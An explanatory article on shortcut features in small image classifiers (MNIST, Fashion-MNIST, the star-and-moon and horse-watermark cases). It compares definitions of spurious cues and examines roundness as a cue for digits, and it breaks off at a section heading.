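# Shortcut features in small image classifiers: round shapes in digits, backgrounds in clothing images, and how wrong predictions expose them

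## Small image classifiers and the tests they pass

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of an image and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are long formulas containing thousands or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure tunes the weights on images that people have already labelled. Nobody specifies what a 7 or a coat looks like, so the network may learn a pattern that goes with the right labels but differs from the one its designers had in mind. Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut feature if it works on the training images and similar test images but fails when conditions change. Small classifiers for digits and clothing are convenient for studying shortcut features because they train quickly and their images contain little besides the object.

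### Two sets of small grey images

The older of the two standard datasets is MNIST, a set of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. *THE MNIST DATABASE*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, describes 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images taken from two collections of the American standards institute NIST. Census Bureau employees wrote one collection and high-school students wrote the other. The makers shrank each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and placed its centre of mass at the middle of a 28 by 28 image. Each of the 784 pixels holds a number from 0 to 255 (full ink). On a screen the digits usually appear as light strokes on an empty black background.

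*Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) uses the same format for 70,000 product photographs from the online retailer Zalando, in ten classes: T-shirt or top, trouser, pullover, dress, coat, sandal, shirt, sneaker, bag and ankle boot. Each class has 6,000 training and 1,000 test images. The original photographs showed each product on a very light grey background. The conversion trims the margins, shrinks the longer side to 28 pixels, sharpens the image, centres the product and inverts the brightness, so the background comes out black and the product light. The dataset leaves out white products because they had too little contrast with the background.

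Both sets are old and easy by current standards, but researchers still use them to try out unusual hardware. For example, *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) uses them to test a quantum learning method.

### From pixels to a class score

The simplest network for such images is a linear classifier. For each class, it has one weight per pixel and a constant called the bias. The program computes a class's score by multiplying each pixel value by its weight, then adding up the products and the bias. Ten classes need 10 × 784 weights and 10 biases, a total of 7,850 numbers. Each class's row of weights can be drawn as an image, which is why the University of Washington's *Lecture 3* describes a linear classifier as having one template per class. A class's score is high when the image's bright pixels fall where the template has large positive weights.

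Scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: it raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all of them. In symbols, with s for the scores and p for the probabilities,

p(class k) = exp(s(k)) / [exp(s(1)) + exp(s(2)) + … ].

Training then needs a single number that measures how wrong a prediction was. For classifiers, this is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

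An example image has four pixels, with brightness 1 at the top left, 0 at the top right, 0.5 at the bottom left and 0 at the bottom right. There are three classes, A, B and C. The weights below follow the same pixel order.

| Class | Weights | Bias | Score | exp(score) | Probability | Loss if this is the true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, −1, 1, 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 12.18 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
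| B | 1, 1, −1, 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.17 | 1.77 |
| C | −1, 0, 1, 2 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 2.77 |

The classifier predicts A. If the label is A, the loss is small and training barely changes the weights. If the label is C, the loss is ten times as large, and the next training step shifts the weights to raise C's score on this image and lower the other two. Training consists of many such steps over batches of images. The loss depends only on the probability of the correct label, regardless of which pixels produced it.

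### Hidden layers and shared filters

A linear classifier has only one template per class, but people write a 4 or a 7 in more than one way. A fully connected network can handle this variation better because it has one or more hidden layers between the pixels and the scores. Each unit in the first hidden layer computes a weighted sum of all 784 pixels and applies a simple nonlinear function, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The class scores are weighted sums of the last hidden layer's outputs, so several partial templates can contribute to one class.

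A fully connected network has no built-in notion of which pixels are neighbours. LeCun et al. (1998) point out in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* that shuffling the pixels of every image in the same fixed order would not change the outcome of training. The network also has to learn from examples that shifting a digit doesn't change its label, because a stroke moved three pixels to the right is multiplied by different weights.

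Convolutional networks have some tolerance to shifts built in. LeNet-5, the digit reader presented by LeCun et al., begins with six filters of 5 by 5 weights. It slides each filter over the image and records the filter's response at every position in a grid called a feature map. Because each filter is reused at every position, the first layer needs only 156 trainable numbers, and shifting the input shifts the feature map without otherwise changing it. The next layer averages the responses over 2 by 2 blocks, which blurs their exact position. After another round of filters and averaging, fully connected layers combine the results. LeCun et al. use the digit 7 to illustrate why exact positions are unnecessary. It can be identified by the end of a roughly horizontal stroke at the upper left, a corner at the upper right and the end of a roughly vertical stroke lower down. LeNet-5 has about 60,000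 trainable numbers. Its original output layer measured distances to a stored pattern for each class, while later versions, such as the one in Dive into Deep Learning's *LeNet*, train with the cross-entropy loss.

The averaging removes only fine position information. LeNet-5's later layers have separate weights for different regions of the final small maps, so whether a stroke sits in the upper or lower half of the image can still affect the score.

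### Typical accuracies

Even a linear classifier does well on the digits in MNIST and the clothing images in Fashion-MNIST. *Experimental Investigation of Time Series Classification Using a Self-Pulsing Microring Resonator Network* (Foradori, Lugnan and colleagues, 2026) reports linear test accuracies of 92.03% on MNIST and 85.17% on Fashion-MNIST, as software baselines for an optical chip. Adding one hidden layer of 120 units raised the MNIST accuracy to 96.53%. In a 2017 benchmark by Xiao and colleagues, a network with 100 hidden units reached about 97% on the digits and 87% on the clothing. LeNet-5 misclassified 0.95% of the MNIST test digits in 1998, and by 2012 a committee of 35 convolutional networks had reduced the error to 0.23%, according to the table LeCun and colleagues kept on the MNIST page.

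The linear classifier gets about 800 of the 10,000 test digits wrong, and LeNet-5 gets about 95 wrong. Adding a hidden layer to a linear classifier raises accuracy by roughly two percentage points on clothing images, much less than on digits.

### What a good test score leaves open

The separate test set is meant to detect memorisation. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, explains that a network trained on all the available data could memorise the answers, so a perfect score on those data would not guarantee good predictions on new images. The usual remedy is an in-distribution test, which uses new images drawn in the same way as the training images. Fashion-MNIST has one because Xiao and colleagues chose the training images at random within each class. MNIST took more work because NIST had intended the census employees' digits for training and the students' digits, which are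 messier and harder to read, for testing. LeCun and colleagues built both the training set and the test set from equal parts of the two collections, and made sure that no writer appears in both sets.

The MNIST test is still a good measure of accuracy on new digits from the same source, even after 25 years of heavy use of the same 10,000 images. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed 50,000 test digits that had never been released, so nobody could have tuned a method on them. A variant of LeNet-5 misclassified 0.82% of the official test digits and 1.08% of the reconstructed ones. This gap is small, so whatever features these networks rely on also work on new digits from the same source.

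A feature that helps a network on the test set may still be peculiar to the source of the images. Yadav and Bottou found a rounding error in the original preparation of MNIST that leaves the average digit half a pixel off centre. Networks trained on correctly centred digits did substantially worse on the standard test set. The standard training and test images share this offset, so a network that fits it scores better.

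The four-pixel classifier can get the same test results with two different strategies. Suppose the bottom-left pixel is exactly half as bright as the top-left one in every training and test image. Setting class A's bottom-left weight to 0 and raising its top-left weight from 2 to 2.5 would then leave every score, probability and loss unchanged. The two versions differ only on images that break this pattern. For example, if the bottom-left pixel is at full brightness and the other three are dark, A's score is 1 with the old weights and 0 with the new ones.

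Zalando's team had argued for replacing MNIST partly because a single pixel is enough to tell most pairs of digits apart. The blog post *Distinguishing pairs of classes on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with just one pixel* (2021) checked this claim on both datasets by fitting a classifier to every pixel separately for each of the 45 pairs of classes, then testing the best pixel on held-out images. One pixel separated 0 from 1 with 99% accuracy, and trousers from sneakers equally well. The hardest pairs were 3 and 5 (76%) and coat and shirt (67%). Fashion-MNIST was easier to separate with one pixel, with 33 pairs at 90% or better against 15 for the digits. Telling two classes apart is a much smaller task than sorting ten, so these results don't mean that full classifiers work from single pixels, but they do show that a classifier can separate trousers from sneakers with 99% accuracy without using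 the shape of a trouser.

Finding out which strategy a network has learned requires a shifted test, which uses images where the link between a cue and the label has been changed or removed. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) built a clean example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They drew 4,000 training images of 200 by 200 pixels, half with a star and half with a moon. The stars appeared only in the top-right and bottom-left quarters, and the moons only in the other two. On these images they trained a fully connected network of three layers with 1,024 ReLU units each, using cross-entropy loss.

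The network classified all the training images correctly. The paper says the network also easily categorised new images with the same placement, but gives no accuracy figure. When the researchers placed 1,000 stars and 1,000 moons at random over the whole canvas, accuracy fell to 51.0% because the network had learned to classify by position.

A strict position rule would produce an accuracy near 50%, the same as guessing, because a star placed at random on the canvas lands in one of the "star" quarters about half the time. A linear classifier can implement this rule with a weight of +1 on every pixel in the star quarters and −1 on every other pixel, which gives each training star a positive score and each training moon a negative one. No in-distribution test could have exposed the rule, since the test images would have followed the same placement.

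Nothing in the training images indicated that the network should use shape rather than position. The main lesson of *Shortcuts*, an essay in The Gradient by three of the paper's authors, is that both features solve the training task, so there is no reason to expect a network to use the one people would choose. The network's design also matters. Geirhos and colleagues used the same 4,000 images to train a convolutional network that averages each feature map over the entire canvas before computing the scores. This averaging removes most information about position, and the network scored 100% on both the training images and the randomly placed ones. LeNet-5 has no such final averaging, so being convolutional would not by itself prevent it from using position.

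Even the perfect score does not establish that the convolutional network recognises shapes. The moons in this dataset are smaller than the stars, so counting white pixels would also separate the classes, as Geirhos and colleagues note. Moving the objects does not change that count. We would need a further test with randomised sizes to tell whether the network responds to shape or area.

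## What makes a feature a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues use their stars and moons example to show where shortcuts fall among all the rules a classifier could follow. They arrange these rules in nested groups, from widest to narrowest.

The widest group contains every possible rule, including useless ones. For example, answering "star" whenever an image contains a white pixel fails even on the training images, because moons have white pixels too. A narrower group contains the rules that get the training images right. Some of these work on no other images, such as a lookup table that stores the 4,000 training images with their labels, and they rely on overfitting features. A still narrower group contains the rules that also pass an in-distribution test, such as sorting by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels. Of these, only sorting by shape, the intended rule, keeps working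 when the objects move or change size. Rules that pass the in-distribution test but fail a shifted one are shortcuts, and the cues they use are shortcut features.

*Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) points out that whether a network takes a shortcut depends on how predictive and how available the cue is, and that networks may prefer a simple spurious cue even to a more informative one. The definition of a shortcut is based on test results and on someone's choice of the shifted test, and includes neither property.

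### Clever Hans and the horse watermark

A shortcut can keep working under some changes in test conditions and fail under others. The best-known example is Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic at exhibitions in Germany in the early 1900s by tapping out answers with his hoof. A commission of 13 people examined him in 1904 and found no trick. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions. Hans still answered correctly when somebody other than his owner asked the questions, which ruled out fraud. But he answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner and only 2 of 35 when he couldn't, and he also failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. Questioners tensed up as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it, and Hans stopped tapping when he saw them relax.

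*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar case in PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object. The paper compares a deep neural network with an older kind of classifier, which summarises the edges in small patches of an image as a long list of numbers called a Fisher vector and passes the list to a linear classifier. Both were scored by average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the images that contain an object above those that don't. Over all 20 classes, the deep network scored 72.1% and the older classifier 60.0%. On horses, their scores were almost the same, at 81.6% and 80.5%.

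The Fisher vector classifier recognised horses partly by a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had one at the bottom or bottom left, and attribution maps, which show how much each pixel contributed to a prediction, were brightest there. When the researchers edited the tag out of a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the car a horse. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the tags got into the benchmark because its makers collected photographs automatically from Flickr, where pictures of horses very often carried a watermark.

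The tag cannot explain the whole score, since four-fifths of the horse photographs lack it. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped similar attribution maps and found that the classifier also responded to horses with riders and to the hurdles of show-jumping arenas. One classifier can therefore combine the intended feature with several shortcuts. The deep network's training images had to be square, so the researchers had filled the margins by repeating the border pixels. On aeroplane photographs this produced plain blue strips, which the network used as a shortcut for identifying aeroplanes.

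### Three criteria for a spurious cue

The horse watermark is easy to classify as a shortcut for three reasons. It doesn't make the animal a horse, most horse images outside the benchmark lack it, and nobody wanted the classifier to look for it. Researchers have treated each reason as a criterion for calling a cue spurious. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined how 287 papers use the word. They found that 126 used it for correlations that don't generalise, 104 for those irrelevant to the task, 80 for those that cause harm, and 53 for those a human wouldn't use, with some papers counted more than once. Only 12 used it in its statistical sense, which concerns causation.

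**Causation.** *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) gives a version of the causal criterion for images: a feature is not spurious if adding it to an image that lacks it would change the image's label. Let Y(z) be the correct label of an image after somebody sets the cue to the value z and leaves everything else alone. The cue is spurious if

Y(z) = Y(z′) for all values z and z′.

A car with a copyright tag is still a car, so the tag is spurious. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, state that a model's output should not change when only a spurious feature changes. If X(z) is the image with the tag in state z, then f(X(z)) should equal f(X(z′)) for a model f. The Fisher vector classifier violates this requirement because its output changes with the tag.

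Applying the criterion requires knowing the correct label of an image that may not exist. Statistics from the collected data can't replace that knowledge. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes, 2023) showed that a model meeting the requirement must produce certain statistical independences, but that finding those independences does not show that the model meets it. The direction of causation can also be unclear. When someone decides to write a 7, that decision causes the strokes, but when someone labels a finished digit, the strokes determine the label. The criterion therefore has to cover cues that constitute the label as well as cues that cause it.

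**Stability.** A cue may instead count as spurious because its link to the label changes between settings. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which deals with predicting how well an algorithm will perform on a given problem, splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part carries extra information about the label during training and none during use:

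P(label | core, spurious) ≠ P(label | core) in training,

P(label | core, spurious) = P(label | core) in use.

Taken literally, this definition doesn't count position as a shortcut in the stars and moons dataset, even though the network used it. Shape fully determines the label there, so position adds no information beyond shape even in training, and the first condition fails. It is safer to consider the cue alone and check whether P(label | cue) changes. An object in the top-right quarter is a star with probability 1 in the training images, but with probability 1/2 when objects are placed randomly.

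**Intention.** The third criterion comes from *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024), a survey that tries to unify the field's vocabulary. A correlation between a feature and the label is spurious if the feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A shortcut appears when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. The survey distinguishes correlations that already exist in the world, such as waterbirds living near water, from those created by how people collected the data, such as the copyright tags.

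This definition does not depend on how strongly the feature correlates with the label. A spurious cue can be perfectly correlated with the label, as position is in the star and moon training set. For this reason, Steinmann and colleagues object to the definition in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which describes a spurious attribute as "non-predictive" of the label.

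### Where the criteria disagree

The three criteria agree about the copyright tag but not about the other cues in this table.

| Cue and task | Does it cause or constitute the label? | Is the link stable? | Do the designers want it used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright tag, to recognise horses | No | No | No |
| Moonlight, to predict tides | No | Yes | Yes, if only the forecast matters |
| Negation, to judge whether a review is positive | Yes | No | Yes, together with the adjective |
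| Water in the background, to recognise waterbirds | No | Yes, in ordinary photographs | No |
| An applicant's gender, to predict past hiring decisions | Yes, if recruiters discriminated | Yes, while they go on doing so | No |

Bell and Wang give the example of moonlight and tides. The phase of the moon affects both the brightness of the night and the range of the tides, so a forecaster can use brightness to predict the tides. Lighting up the beach would not move the water, which makes the correlation spurious in the statistical sense. But the correlation is natural and stable, so the forecaster has no reason to avoid using it.

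Negation is the reverse case, a cue that affects the label although its statistical link to the label is unstable. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, analysed it with a small artificial grammar for restaurant reviews. Suppose that on one website, 10% of positive reviews contain a negation ("wasn't disappointing") and 40% of negative ones do ("wasn't delicious"). If positive and negative reviews are equally common, a review with a negation is positive with probability 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 20%. On another website, where both kinds use negation equally often, the probability is 50%. Yet on both sites, inserting "not" into a sentence reverses its meaning. Eisenstein concludes that defining spuriousness meaningfully requires knowledge of the subject matter.

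In the waterbird example, whether the background is a shortcut depends most directly on what the designers want. Water would still predict waterbirds in a representative collection of photographs, because waterbirds live on or near water. Steinmann and colleagues call the correlation spurious because the task is to classify the bird by its own characteristics. They add that if the designers wanted to classify birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's appearance the spurious one.

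In the hiring case, intention conflicts with the other two criteria. Amazon built a tool that learned from earlier hiring decisions and came to favour men. If the earlier recruiters had favoured men, gender was one of the causes of the labels, and using it would have improved the tool's score on a test of further decisions by the same recruiters. Roundness in handwritten digits is also disputed, because a closed loop is part of what defines a 0.

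Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, note that the field still has no unified definition, and propose one that compares two features within a particular model. Take all pairs of images that differ in feature A but agree in feature B. For each pair, write 1 if the model gives both images the same label and 0 if not, then subtract 1 if their true labels are the same. The average over all pairs is S(A). S(B) is the same average over pairs that differ in B but agree in A. Feature A is a shortcut relative to B if S(A) is smaller than S(B), and the size of the shortcut bias is

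[S(B) − S(A)] / 2.

For the stars and moons, let A be position and B be shape, and suppose the network labels images by position alone. Two stars in different kinds of quarter get different labels even though their true labels match, so S(A) is −1. A star and a moon in the same quarter get the same label even though their true labels differ, so S(B) is 1. The bias is then 1, the maximum. A network that labeled images by shape would score 0 on both averages and have no bias.

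The measure works well for comparing two named features, but it is too broad as a definition. Li and colleagues prove that if a core feature exists, every classifier with an accuracy above 0 and below 1 has some shortcut relative to that feature, even if the classifier makes only scattered mistakes on unusual images. They also say that a shortcut should be easy to learn, but their formula does not measure how easy a feature is to learn.

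### Neighbouring terms

Researchers often use "shortcut" interchangeably with several overlapping terms. Ye and colleagues list shortcuts, dataset biases, group robustness and simplicity bias as names under which people have studied spurious correlations. The differences matter because a remedy for one problem may not help with another.

**Overfitting** produces a gap between the training score and the in-distribution test score, but a shortcut does not. Lapuschkin and colleagues do write that the Fisher vector classifier "overfitted" the benchmark, but they put the word in quotation marks and mean that the classifier adapted to a peculiarity of the whole collection. The test photographs had the same tags, so new test images from that source would not have revealed the problem.

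**Adversarial perturbations** are small changes to an image's pixels, usually invisible to people, calculated to make a classifier give a wrong answer. A perturbation changes one image, while a shortcut feature is a regularity across many. The two are connected by non-robust features, a term used by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, and non-robust if small permitted changes to x can destroy that correlation.

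To test whether such features carry real information, the researchers slightly altered each photograph in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, so that a standard network classified it as another class. They then relabelled the photograph as that class. To a person, the images looked unchanged and the new labels looked wrong. A network trained on these images still classified ordinary test photographs well, so the invisible patterns generalised to new images, which overfitting features do not.

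Shortcuts can be robust features, although some authors define them as non-robust. A copyright tag, for example, is easy to see and survives small pixel changes. Geirhos and colleagues claim only that shortcut learning may partly explain adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful, arguing that a network should be able to learn good general representations from truly useful features alone.

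Backdoor attacks are more similar to the horse watermark. The attacker adds a small patch to some training images and labels them all as one class, so that the patch later triggers that label. Steinmann and colleagues treat this as a deliberately planted spurious correlation.

In causal analysis, a **confounder** is a common cause of two variables. A bird's build and abilities affect where it lives and determine whether it counts as a waterbird, so they link the background to the label. These characteristics are the confounder, and the water is the shortcut feature. Many machine learning papers call the shortcut feature itself the confounder, but Steinmann and colleagues advise against this usage.

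A shortcut can arise without a confounder. If A influences B and B influences C, then A predicts C until somebody changes B directly. Selection can also create a link. In an example from Veitch and colleagues, a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do, genre will predict ratings in the dataset.

Social bias and shortcuts overlap, but they are different. The copyright tag was a shortcut that disadvantaged nobody. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, 95% of the people with blond hair are women, and models trained to name hair colour tend to use gender as a cue. Bell and Wang observe that researchers call this correlation spurious because gender is a protected attribute, although it is unlikely to cause much harm. An image generator that draws nearly all nurses as women reproduces a stable fact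 about the profession, and people may object to the result even though the correlation holds on new data.

### Is a shortcut only a human preference?

One can object that "shortcut" describes what people wanted a model to do, not a fault in the model. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues argue that a tail or a pair of ears is therefore no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive pattern. They call adversarial vulnerability a "human-centric phenomenon" for this reason.

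*Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) trained an anomaly detector to pick out horse photographs as anomalies against a large collection of other images. The model responded more strongly to the watermarks, and to bars, grids and fences, than to the horses. According to the paper, these cues separated the training images well, and the model had no information that they would be unwanted later.

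Buckner (2020) makes a philosophical version of the objection in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*. He compares the unexplained cues that networks use to artifacts such as lens flares, the streaks that a bright light produces in a camera. A flare isn't part of the scene, but it carries information about where the light is. Photographers usually treat flares as defects, but the director J. J. Abrams wanted them in his *Star Trek* films. Whether something is an artifact can therefore depend on the purpose.

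Buckner links this to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before a certain time or blue after it. Every emerald examined before that time fits both "green" and "grue", so we cannot decide from the observations alone which word to use in predictions about later emeralds. The star and moon images leave the choice between shape and position open in the same way.

The objection is right that the training data do not single out the intended rule. But designers can state where the classifier is supposed to work, so calling a feature a shortcut need not be a matter of taste. If the task is to find horses in photographs from any source, then labeling a tagged car as a horse is an error, whether or not a human would use the tag. If the task is only to label more photographs from the same benchmark, with the same tags, then using the tag is not a failure.

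The range of distributions must have limits. Bell and Wang point out that any given correlation will break under some distributions, so no rule can work under all of them, and an unlimited range would make every correlation spurious. They also found that researchers rarely say which distributions they have in mind. Veitch and colleagues define the range precisely by keeping the causal relations and class proportions fixed and letting only the non-causal link between cue and label vary. For the horse classifier, this range would include sets of photographs with the usual share of horses but with tags on any kind of picture.

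Even with a stated range, a low score on a shifted test does not prove that a shortcut is to blame, because the new images may be harder. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a paper on robots that follow verbal instructions, addresses this problem with two tasks and two visual cues. In training, task A always comes with cue A and task B with cue B. In testing, the paper swaps the cues and counts how often the robot attempts the task that the cue accompanied in training, so fumbling the instructed task does not add to the count.

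A cue is a shortcut feature if it fails under conditions that the task is meant to cover. The designers' intentions determine those conditions, and failures under them are the evidence that a cue is a shortcut. This definition has a drawback for anyone who cares about how a classifier reaches its answers. If every star is larger than every moon wherever the classifier will be used, counting white pixels is not a shortcut, even though nobody intended the classifier to tell them apart that way.

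## Round shapes as a cue for digits

A handwritten 0 is round in at least four ways. Its stroke closes into a loop, the loop encloses one hole, the outer edge curves all the way round, and the centre is empty. Other digits have only some of these properties. An 8 encloses two holes but has ink near its centre, where the strokes cross. A 3 is curved but has no hole. A 0 that isn't quite closed has an empty centre but no hole. A network that "recognises zeros by their roundness" could be using any of these properties, so each needs its own test.

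### Measuring roundness

Holes are the easiest to define. A program converts the grey image to black and white and groups neighbouring background pixels into regions. The region that touches the edge of the image is the outside, and any other region is a hole. *Encoding Robust Topological Signatures for Hyperdimensional Computing* (2026) builds a shape classifier partly on holes, because no affine transformation (any mix of shifting, turning, stretching and slanting) creates or removes them. But the number of holes can't distinguish a 6 from a 9, because each has one hole and only its position differs. *The Ring of Algebraic Functions on Persistence Bar Codes* (2013) captures position by sweeping across the rows and columns of each MNIST digit and recording where any loops appear.

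*β-number and Its Applications to Data Science* (2026) measures curvature with a number that is small for shapes close to a straight line and grows as a shape departs from one. Over 10,000 MNIST digits, the number was much higher for 0 and much lower for 1 than for the other eight digits, which were similar to one another. The number falls as a 0 becomes flatter, even though the 0 still has its hole.

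The empty centre is the simplest feature to measure, by averaging the brightness of a few middle pixels, but this average depends on where the digit sits. A 1 drawn near the left edge leaves the centre as empty as a 0 does.

### How far hole counting goes

Suppose a classifier receives only the number of holes in each image, all ten digits are equally common, and everyone writes the 4 with an open top.

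| Holes | Digits | Share of images | Chance that the best guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 60% | 1 in 6 |
| 1 | 0, 6, 9 | 30% | 1 in 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 10% | Certain |

The best possible accuracy is 0.6 × 1/6 + 0.3 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 1, or 30%. Information theory gives a second way to express the limit. Identifying one of ten equally likely digits takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The digit fixes the hole count here, so the information that the count carries about the digit is

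−(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.3 bits.

Linear classifiers reach about 92% on MNIST, so they must be using a great deal besides the number of holes.

A classifier trained only on 0 and 1 can reach 100% accuracy from roundness alone, because every 0 has a hole and no 1 does. Hole count also separates 3 from 8 and 5 from 6. In all, it separates 27 of the 45 pairs of digits, but not the other 18, such as 6 and 9 or 1 and 7. A network trained on all ten digits therefore cannot get every training image right from roundness alone.

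Real handwriting doesn't always match the table. If writers left 5% of their zeros open, the accuracy of telling 0 from 1 by hole count would drop to 97.5%. Some people write a 2 with a small loop at the lower left, which gives it a hole. Researchers disagree about the 4. *Intrinsic Hierarchical Clustering Behavior Recovers Higher Dimensional Shape Information* (2020) counts it among the digits with one hole, while *MNIST-PRO* (2026) groups it with 1 and 7 as a simple stroke figure. If everybody closed the 4, the hole count would carry slightly more information, 1.36 bits. If half of all fours were closed, it would carry only 1.24 bits, because the same digit would appear with either count. The best accuracy stays at 30% in both cases.

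Holes are much more useful when combined with their position. *A Topological "Reading" Lesson* (2019) described each MNIST digit by 28 numbers that record loops and connected pieces and where they appear in the image. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, was about as accurate with these 28 numbers as with the pixels. The method was also brittle, and it classified a 9 as a 4 because the writer hadn't closed the top loop.

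A digit can have a distinctive hole count and still be hard to classify from its pixels. *Topological Learning in Multi-Class Data Sets* (2023) treats the images of each digit as a cloud of points in a space with one dimension per pixel. Its analysis suggests that the clouds for 0 and 1 are the easiest to separate and that 8, the only digit with two holes, may be the hardest digit.

### Templates that respond to a ring

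A linear classifier can separate round digits from straight ones without detecting a hole. For example, in a 3 by 3 pixel image, a 0 could be a ring of eight bright pixels around a dark centre, and a 1 could be a bright middle column. The classifier can give the pixels directly left and right of the centre a weight of +1, the centre −2, and the other six pixels 0. It then labels the image 0 if the weighted sum is positive and 1 if it is negative.

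| Image | Score | Predicted digit | Actual holes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ring | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Middle column | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ring with a gap at the top | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Left and right columns, not joined | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Left column only | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The classifier gets both standard digits right. Opening the ring at the top doesn't change the score, and two unconnected bars score as high as a 0. The last row shows a 1 shifted one pixel to the left. The classifier labels it 0 because there is ink beside the centre and none at the centre.

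The full-sized images in MNIST allow the same strategy, which is more reliable there because every digit is centred. In the pairwise experiment, one pixel was enough to tell 0 from 1, so the distinction does not require detecting a loop. A dark pixel has brightness 0 and adds nothing to the score whatever its weight, which is why some attribution maps leave the centre of a 0 blank. The empty centre helps a 0 only by avoiding the penalty that a 1 incurs for its bright centre.

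The partial templates in a network's hidden layers do not have to match recognisable parts of digits. 3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network* examines a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 16 units each, which classifies about 96% of new digits correctly. The hope behind this design was that the first hidden layer would respond to short edges and the second to larger parts of digits. Instead, the first layer's trained weights look almost random, with some loose blobs.

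A convolutional network could count holes exactly. In a black-and-white image, it would count the bright pixels, subtract the number of bright pairs that share a side, and add the number of all-bright 2 by 2 blocks. The result equals the number of separate pieces minus the number of holes, if pixels that touch only at a corner count as separate. For the complete ring this gives 8 − 8 + 0 = 0, which is one piece minus one hole. For the ring with a gap it gives 7 − 6 + 0 = 1, which is one piece and no hole. Each term depends only on small patches, so small filters followed by a sum over the whole image could compute it. Training may not lead a network to this solution, since the cruder template already works on centred digits.

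### Telling 5 from 6 and 0 from 9

*Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (Tan, Liu and Lin, 2026) provides evidence about which parts of a round digit a network uses. The paper's network multiplies the 784 pixel values by a learned matrix before ordinary layers process them. A penalty during training pushes whole columns of this matrix to zero, which stops the corresponding pixels from affecting the prediction. On all ten digits, the network kept about 457 pixels and reached 97.3% accuracy, compared with 95.8% for an ordinary network.

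Tan and colleagues then applied the method to fives and sixes only and mapped the pixels that mattered for each digit. Recognizing a 6 depended on the connected region at the lower left and the curve along the right side. Recognizing a 5 depended on its head at the upper right, its neck and the horizontal stroke at the bottom, all areas where a 6 is blank.

The bowl of a 6 closes at the lower left, where the bowl of a 5 stays open. A network can therefore exploit the difference in hole count by checking for ink in that region, without tracing the loop. But the selected pixels also include the head of the 5 and other areas unrelated to closure, so the result does not show that the loop decides the prediction. The evidence is a map of pixels, with no accuracy figure for this pair. A more direct test would be to close the bowl of a 5 with a short stroke at the lower left, leave its head unchanged,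 and check whether the predicted label changes.

The digits 0 and 9 share a round part. *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023) trained a network to describe each image through 20 visual concepts it learned by itself. Of the five most frequent concepts, 0 and 9 shared three and differed in one, at the lower end of the 9's vertical stroke. When the researchers removed that concept and had the network redraw the image, the 9 looked like a 0. They suggest that another concept may respond to the missing stroke that would complete a circle, in which case a gap can also be a cue.

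In *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, Lin and Fukuyama (2026) trained a convolutional network on 20,000 MNIST images. They used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the pixels, to compare the average explanation for each digit. The explanations for 0 and 1 resembled those for 8, while 2, 3 and 6 resembled 5, and 4 resembled 9. If hole count dominated the network's decisions, digits with the same number of holes should have similar explanations, but 6, which has one hole, was grouped with 2, 3 and 5, which have none. This is only weak evidence against a role for holes, because the same stroke falls on different pixels in different images and averaging blurs it, as Lin and Fukuyama point out.

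### Is roundness spurious if it belongs to the digit?

Causation, stability and intention, the three criteria for a spurious cue, give different verdicts on different kinds of roundness.

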